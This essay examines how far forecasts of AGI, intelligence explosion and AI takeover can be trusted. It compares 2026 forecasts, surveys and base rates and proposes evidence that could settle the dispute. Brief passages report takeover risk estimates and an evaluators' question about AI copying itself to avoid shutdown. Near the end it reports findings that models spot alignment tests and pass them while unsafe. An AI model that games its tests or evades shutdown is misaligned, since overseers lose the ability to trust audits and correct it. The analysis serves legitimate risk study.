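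A speaker's motive matters when other people have to take the speaker's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has greatly sped up a company's research. The company would announce a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, the reader should put the chance of a real speed-up at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If an independent reviewer would report a speed-up 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the reviewer's report alone should raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

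By this reasoning, readers can disregard the motive behind an argument that anyone can examine. Good's premises are equally strong or weak no matter who wrote them. Anthropic had a strong motive to exaggerate its part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders could run the Lean check themselves. Motive matters more for the company's figures on its own productivity, because the public can't check them. METR's review only partly makes up for this, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

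### Who gains from denying the risk?

The same allowance applies to people who dismiss the danger. Jensen Huang, who gives AI doomsday "a 0% chance", runs a company whose sales would suffer if governments slowed AI down. Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise* reports that Nvidia was also among the chip companies that agreed to buy Anthropic shares in a separate $26 billion sale. It adds that AI-related shares had just fallen sharply because investors expected tougher regulation of data centres. Anyone who owns such shares has a reason to hope the warnings are wrong.

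Nick Clegg called the warnings speculative while he was Meta's president of global affairs. Politicians who promise to win a race with China have an obvious reason to call the race safe. Swoboda and colleagues note that industries have usually played risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so their conclusions should be discounted somewhat too. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, but the money at stake is tiny by comparison.

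The AI industry's most profitable message is probably that AI is both enormously powerful and under control. Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction contradicts the claim of control, and Bender's view that AI is mostly hype contradicts the claim of power, so commercial interest explains neither view well. It is a stronger reason to doubt executives who promise wonders and say that the risks are manageable.

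Huang's "0%" should therefore count for little as testimony, but his argument that engineers can find and fix faults in AI systems still deserves an answer. OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports that argument. The company fixed many flaws, but only after it had missed early warnings.

### When is speculation bad?

Newport compares debates about controlling superintelligence to a conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. A commenter on his essay replied that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning one, and many expected to succeed, people should certainly discuss fences. Planning for any new danger involves some speculation, though speculation can be done badly.

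Some speculation can't be tested because its supporters can explain away any result. Sometimes supporters postpone a predicted date only because the old one has passed. O'Sullivan complains that AGI is always five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to have to answer for being wrong. Speculation can also rely on vivid detail instead of evidence. One participant in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that wonderful stories make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't show that it poses the greatest risk.

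Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

*AI 2027* is quite testable up to the point where its AI escapes control, because it gives dates and numbers, some of which people can already check. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 are in the same range, though they cover all kinds of progress, not just algorithmic. Ramez Naam's figures for real tasks are far below the scenario's. Its authors have moved their dates both later and earlier as evidence came in, as forecasters should.

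The later part is much weaker as a forecast. Nothing in the evidence supports a committee vote of 6–4 or the killing of almost everyone in mid-2030. Those scenes are one illustration among many. Their detail is useful for finding gaps in a plan, but it is no reason to think the events more probable.

El Louadi's paper offers a sceptical scenario in which AI progress stays smooth and under human direction while a financial bubble inflates talk of superintelligence. This scenario is also testable, but the paper's two main charts are poor evidence for it. The first shows "observed" progress as a smooth line with no acceleration. El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in training compute, using a formula in which more compute brings steady improvement, so it couldn't have shown AI speeding up its own development even if that had been happening.

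The second chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose. But the best models already scored above 85% in 2023, so they had little room to improve. Epoch AI has since found that progress on broader measures sped up in 2024. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen AI improve itself without human help. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against one, though, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research.

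His claim about a bubble is harder to judge. He wrote in late 2025 that revenues lagged far behind valuations. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew about twelvefold in a year, but Observer reports that the company has also committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing. The AI boom could still turn out to be a bubble, which would be bad for shareholders and might slow research for years, but that wouldn't show that the technology doesn't work. Many investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s lost their money, but the companies still built thousands of miles of track.

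## How far can forecasts and expert opinion be trusted?

People with nothing to gain from a prediction can still get it wrong. Forecasters have no earlier arrival of superintelligence to learn from, and in 2026 well-informed people gave dates that were decades apart. The gap exists partly because they really disagreed and partly because they were answering different questions.

### The main forecasts of 2026

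The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave some of the earliest dates. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They extended several recent trends to get their dates. The share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated points to late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity point to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding about Anthropic's speed-up, gives February 2027. Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from independent sources.

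Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds of one if developers build as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. In an interview a few days later, he also gave figures for the coming year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*). Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts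 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) reports that the autumn's mathematical results and METR's findings changed his view.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes "superforecasters", who earned the title through unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting contests, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive are from April and May 2026 and appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

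AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much wider range of researchers. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited people who had published at six leading venues, about 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

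The last two rows of the table come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. They show its list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work | The same | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
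| Christiano | Superintelligence | Developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| Institute's expert panel | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Most panellists agree before 2100 that this has happened | Median 2050 |
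| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation | The same | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus users | One system passes four tests, including school mathematics and an old video game | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car | None | Median October 2032 |

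### How much of the gap is wording?

The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. On the same condition, the panel gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which become 20% and 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is an approximation, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't show what any particular panellist believes.

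The panel's definition is also demanding, since a system that failed at a single office profession would not count as AGI even if it had already taken over AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October survey of 103 researchers that used a looser definition, a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22% said such a system already existed and another 24% expected one within two years. Just over half also said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Most respondents to the AAAI survey had similarly doubted that scaling would be enough. The October sample is small and may not represent the whole field.

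The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the answers differ so much. People may imagine abstract abilities when they read "task" and a particular nurse or priest when they read "occupation". Since a change of wording moved the answer so far, neither date deserves much confidence.

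Questions about catastrophe differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Its expert panel gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline, and got a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A takeover that left everyone alive would count for Christiano but not for the institute's panel. But this difference can't explain the whole gap between their estimates, because Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover.

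Some critics object to how the institute frames its questions. One asked panellists to estimate what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable option. A share of votes also differs from a probability, since someone certain of moderate progress might still expect 30% of colleagues to vote for something else. However, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that researchers often ask what other people will say because doing so encourages honest answers.

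Some forecasts are hard to test because they hold only under certain conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, yet Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run within three weeks of the forecast. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether the slowdown was large enough to excuse the miss.

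### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, and the theorem prediction arguably not until 2026, with that year's language models. In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

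Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for their 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To". More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like those that had already failed. If forecasters keep placing human-level AI about twenty years away as the decades pass, they aren't responding to evidence. However, people who publish a date may be more optimistic than colleagues who don't, so the collection may not represent what researchers thought at the time.

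The recent surveys don't fit this pattern. Between 2016 and 2024, the median date for AI Impacts' "every task" question moved from 2061 to 2042, so the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their estimates. The groups could still all be wrong in the same way, since they read the same news.

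Company heads have given dates too, and Lockwood keeps a list of them. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than people within two years, while the head of the Chinese company Baidu put AGI more than ten years away. Musk's deadline has passed, and AI still shows poor judgement on open-ended work. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, so his forecast has a year left to run. In 2026 he gave a vaguer deadline of "much less than 5 years" for AI able to do most or all jobs. In September 2024 Altman predicted "a few thousand days", which could mean 2030 or 2035.

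### Predictions that came too late

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about benchmarks, underestimating AI's progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to make forecasts and try to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

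The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about every new technology. They expected machines to capture many times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the machines actually did, and they expected clean hydrogen to cost about half as much as it did.

The panel started in 2025 has also underestimated AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in one 2025 survey gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's proof about fluids appeared the following year. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

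These errors don't cancel out the older ones, because they concern different things. Predictions of a machine that can do everything have been too early, while predictions of success at particular tasks that a computer can mark have been too late. We would expect this if general ability is harder to reach than success on any given test. It would be a mistake to make every AGI date earlier just because benchmark forecasts underestimated the pace of progress.

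The tournament also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### The authors of *AI 2027* mark their own work

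*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its writers to grade it. They compared its predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the story (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in about March 2028. In August they raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. At 80%, the midpoint of that range, the coder would arrive in September 2027.

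The forecasters were grading themselves, and combining many different kinds of predictions into one speed takes judgement. The early grades also cover the easier part of the forecast, before AI is supposed to transform AI research.

Their forecasts had moved later after the story came out, and then earlier again. The table gives median dates for an "automated coder", which exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

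| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These dates are so unstable because they depend on how much AI already speeds up programmers, which nobody has measured well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) assumes that AI has doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or until May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 4% faster, the low end of Kokotajlo's range, the same trend would reach 20 times normal speed in spring 2030. If it had made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, the trend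 would reach that level in September 2027.

METR then published a report on Anthropic, and its figures implied a speed-up so large that even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given it less than a 4% chance. The group responded by moving its forecasts earlier, and Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. That is a reasonable direction to move, but the low probability is also a reason to doubt that the speed-up was so large, especially since Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for it. The group says it couldn't reach firm conclusions about why its model had been wrong.

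Large revisions aren't a sign of bad faith. In August Lifland gave an 80% range for the automated coder of June 2027 to October 2070, so his new date was not far outside what he already thought possible. Mowshowitz complained on thezvi that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since METR had mostly confirmed what the companies were already saying, and he worried that some were now overreacting. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both shortened their forecasts partly because of the same report, so their agreement in November is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

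### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree if they listened to each other for long enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and described the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts.

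The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing in online discussions and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. If humans permanently lost control but a large population survived, that would not count, although Carlsmith's estimate includes it.

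| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Little of even that small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

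Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

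Events before 2030 also seemed unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

The study chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it exaggerates how divided experts are in general. It also took place before AI agents had attacked a real company. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour could change their minds, so a repeat in 2026 might have produced different results.

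### Which past should count?

Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Forecasters call such a starting point a base rate, meaning the frequency of similar events in the past, but it is hard to decide which events are similar.

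The long record of failed prophecies is one possible guide to how far forecasts of superintelligence can be trusted. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Lewis Strauss, who headed the American atomic energy programme, said in 1954 that children of the time would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. Clever people with detailed arguments have been wrong about doom and paradise many times, which is a good reason not to accept a new prediction just because it sounds convincing.

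The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against extinction than against other outcomes. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any surviving civilisation will have records only of failed ones. Some other warnings failed partly because people acted on them, for example by banning the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Neither point excuses failed predictions of paradise, since people would welcome paradise and be alive to record it.

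The other candidate is the growth of the world economy. In a 2008 essay, "Economics of the Singularity", the economist Robin Hanson estimated that human production doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth has therefore sped up twice, first by a factor of nearly 300 and then by a factor of 60. Another 60-fold speedup would make the economy double every three months.

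Even people who accept this history can get very different base rates from it. Two changes in roughly 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, or a 0.2% chance in any decade. But the farming economy doubled only about eleven times before industry replaced it. If eras of growth typically last eleven doublings, and the world economy now doubles every 15 to 25 years, the chance is roughly 4% to 6% a decade. Counting in doublings instead of calendar years therefore raises the estimate by a factor of 20 or 30, and two events are too few to show which method is right.

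Hanson's figures for early history are guesses based mainly on population. Both changes also took generations to spread, so they are better evidence for another great transformation than for one that happens within a few years. A base rate is also only a starting point. Someone who began at 0.2% ought to raise that estimate a lot on learning that machines had begun to do scientific research, which had not happened in any earlier decade.

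### Probabilities without precedent

Forecasting skill is real, but its record covers recurring events, such as elections and wars. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged those 60 days ahead. That result is impressive, but 300 days is far short of ten years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

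AI may not make these forecasts more trustworthy. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody has yet shown that such systems do as well on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. A government would most want answers to questions of this kind, such as how much a six-month pause would reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

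Christiano says that his figures rest on no quantitative model or set of similar events, and that any number is subjective opinion. Some researchers refuse to give one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it low, and a third group said that too little is known for any estimate, so an average would match almost nobody's view.

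A numerical forecast can still be useful if it commits someone to a date and a definition. Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts showed that much depends on how fast programmers work with AI, which a company can measure. Within weeks, the panel's forecasts showed that its experts had expected slower progress than was already under way. Neither kind of forecast can establish the chance of an event like a takeover, because testing a 10% estimate would require many similar cases, and there is only one world to observe.

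Some decisions can be made without a precise estimate of the risk. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die just as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is a good argument for modest precautions such as better security and outside inspection. It works less well for halting AI development for years, which could delay new medicines and let a rival move ahead. Because a halt has such serious drawbacks, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, and the people who studied the question together for eight weeks could not agree on that.

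## What evidence would tell the competing views apart?

The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 study spent eight weeks on the same evidence and barely changed their minds. This may be because most developments in AI fit both views. An observation helps tell the views apart only if it is much more likely under one than the other.

### How much one result is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives an intelligence explosion before 2030 a 20% chance. A certain test result has a 50% chance of appearing if an explosion is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain an explosion, and the result appears in 100 of those. It also appears in 40 of the other 800. Of the 140 futures with the result, 100 contain an explosion, so anyone who sees the result should raise their estimate to about 71%. If the result doesn't appear, 860 futures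 remain, 100 of them with an explosion, and the estimate should fall to about 12%.

The ratio of 50% to 5% determines how far the estimate moves. A result with chances of 95% and 90% would raise the estimate only from 20% to 21%, however impressive it looked. A second result as strong as the first would raise the estimate from 71% to 96%, but only if the two were independent. Two calculations based on Anthropic's internal scores would share most of their possible errors, so the second would add much less.

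### Where the two best-known views agree

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", attended a workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and found none. Carlini brought in some of their co-authors and drafted a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which lists eleven points of agreement.

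Five of these are forecasts. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do almost everything top humans can do, but faster and cheaper. The second is that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years. The third is that most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon, perhaps by 2027 or 2028. The fourth is that even in 2029, AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived. The fifth is that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

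The other six concern policy. Both groups think that nobody has solved alignment, that AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that audits and transparency help. They want governments to employ people who understand the technology. They also think that AI's spread through the economy is generally good and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* group mainly about whether a company could build strong AGI inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group expects rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research, and thinks the remaining failures on simple errands will probably disappear within ten years. They also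 disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can manage AI whose goals are imperfect, while the *AI 2027* group expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

The saturation of benchmarks therefore does little to show which group is right. Both had allowed that AI might beat people at ARC-AGI-3, for example. But their near-term forecasts have since diverged. In 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors behind the statement gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026 their group thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is a narrower achievement than strong AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor have not moved in the same direction, so the next two years should provide better evidence for deciding between the two views than 2025 could.

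### Six things to watch

The table compares what we would expect by the end of 2029 under three views. The middle view is close to that of Ramez Naam and Noah Smith. A dagger (†) marks the author's own thresholds, and people who hold these views might choose others. The fivefold speed-up comes from OpenAI's safety framework, and growth of 30% a year is Tom Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

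| Observation | Explosion before 2030 | Fast progress, no explosion | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up, measured by outsiders | Fivefold for several months, and still rising | 1.5 to 3 times† | Under 1.5 times outside easily checked work† |
| Month-long real tasks finished without help | Over 80% in most fields† | Over 80% in software, under half elsewhere† | Under 20%†, and failures on simple errands |
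| Software progress on a fixed supply of chips for experiments | Each doubling of efficiency is quicker than the last | Doublings continue but get slower | Progress nearly stops within two years† |
| Skills that are hard to check | Catch up with mathematics and programming within a year† | Improve, but stay several years behind† | Improve mainly through long use in each field |
| Output and employment | Little change at first, then growth towards 30% a year | Jumps in a few industries | Growth near its usual rate, with most people still in work |
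| AI agents under audit | Safeguards fail more often as ability grows | No firm prediction | Ordinary safeguards keep working |

The fifth row is a poor early test because even people who expect an explosion think the economy will change late, so growth of 2% in 2028 would hardly count against their view. The third and fourth rows are better tests because they concern conditions an explosion needs and could produce clear results before one began. Anthropic's current research speed-up, about twofold, is compatible with all three views, since METR measured it mainly on work that is easy to check.

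The last row concerns control more than speed. The useful evidence would be whether isolation and monitoring work as well on the next few generations of models as on this one. Another incident like the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't tell the two views apart, because both groups expect AI systems to keep misbehaving.

Audits may also become less informative. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake. If a safe model passes an alignment test 95% of the time and a dangerous model passes 20% of the time, a pass is strong evidence of safety. But if the dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

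### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what researchers would need to know. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Pachocki, Clark and Yoshua Bengio, who, like Hinton, is a pioneer of neural networks. The paper focuses on software because a company can deploy a better model almost immediately, adding to the research workforce that builds the next one.

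Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from the amount of text that models generate. OpenAI can produce roughly 10¹³ fragments of text a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

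Four things might weaken the loop, and the evidence on each has gaps.

- **Diminishing returns.** Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r*, the returns to research, in three areas of AI and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, the level an explosion has to exceed, and one of them reaches down to 0.38.
- **Computing power and data.** The compute bottleneck remains an open question, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028, so models would have to learn more from their own attempts.
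- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** One theoretical study found that fast enough automation could overcome them, but there are no measurements of which tasks will resist longest.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, but how far that can go is unclear.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress could become after full automation if *r* stayed at its central values and nothing else slowed it. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. With their averages of 1.40 for λ (how much extra effort helps) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

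This result looks too fast because λ is 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, even though, according to the paper, researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 44 months. But the calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump that would come from suddenly adding millions of researchers.

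The paper's supplement gives further reasons to distrust estimates of *r*. Computing power and software improved together in the past, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from more computing power. That would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, a rough substitute for hours of work. Economists have tested these growth models only where growth was a few per cent a year.

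Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence, and that AI does not yet help with research enough to start one but is probably getting close. They also accept that AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people more time to respond.

### What companies could report

Most of the missing data exists only inside AI companies, which use their best models before anyone outside sees them. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify what to measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on three questions.

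| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Is an explosion likely? | How far chips, data, slow experiments and stubborn tasks hold research back, and how the company divides its spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI makes, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient |
| Are people still in control? | Who decides to use AI more widely in research, how staff oversee it, where it affects important decisions, and what has gone wrong |

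Estimates of *r* depend on the division of spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes further measures, including AI scores on research tasks alongside human scores, and time horizons at several success rates. It recommends recording safety research separately, because AI might speed up work on capabilities without speeding up work on safety.

Companies could still choose flattering definitions. If a model writes the code for an experiment that a person designed, either could get credit. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest placing independent auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at nuclear power stations.

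### Experiments that could settle some of it

A randomised trial inside a company would be the best way to measure how much AI helps researchers. Because many people now refuse to work without AI, the company could give some teams its newest model and others the one from six months earlier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raises research effort by about 15%. If the two models were five points apart, teams with the newer one would have to get about twice as much done for the loop to sustain itself. At their estimate of 9% per point, those teams would get about 1.5 times as much done. A large trial could tell those results apart. It couldn't show whether faster teams make the whole company faster, or what would happen once AI worked without people.

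METR has looked for a cheaper substitute. Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR's own staff working with a coding agent to test whether such records can be used to estimate how much time AI saves. According to the *Notes*, the method gives only an upper limit on the gain.

A company could run a version of the staffing experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, giving several groups the same computing budget but very different numbers of AI researchers. If ten times as many researchers made hardly any more progress, a software-only explosion would look much less likely. The experiment would also separate the effect of better software from that of more chips, which historical data can't do. But it would test only today's AI researchers, and better ones might learn more from each experiment. Any improvement found on small models would also need to be checked at full size, which takes a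 lot of computing power.

Unpublished research problems could test an AI's judgement as well as its engineering. Kirgis and colleagues used two, but scientists could give many more to an outside body. Every six months, that body would set agents new problems and hide from the judges whether a person or an AI had done the work. Results over several rounds would show whether AI's judgement was improving as fast as its programming. The test couldn't show whether AI can find a question worth asking, because a person would already have chosen the question.

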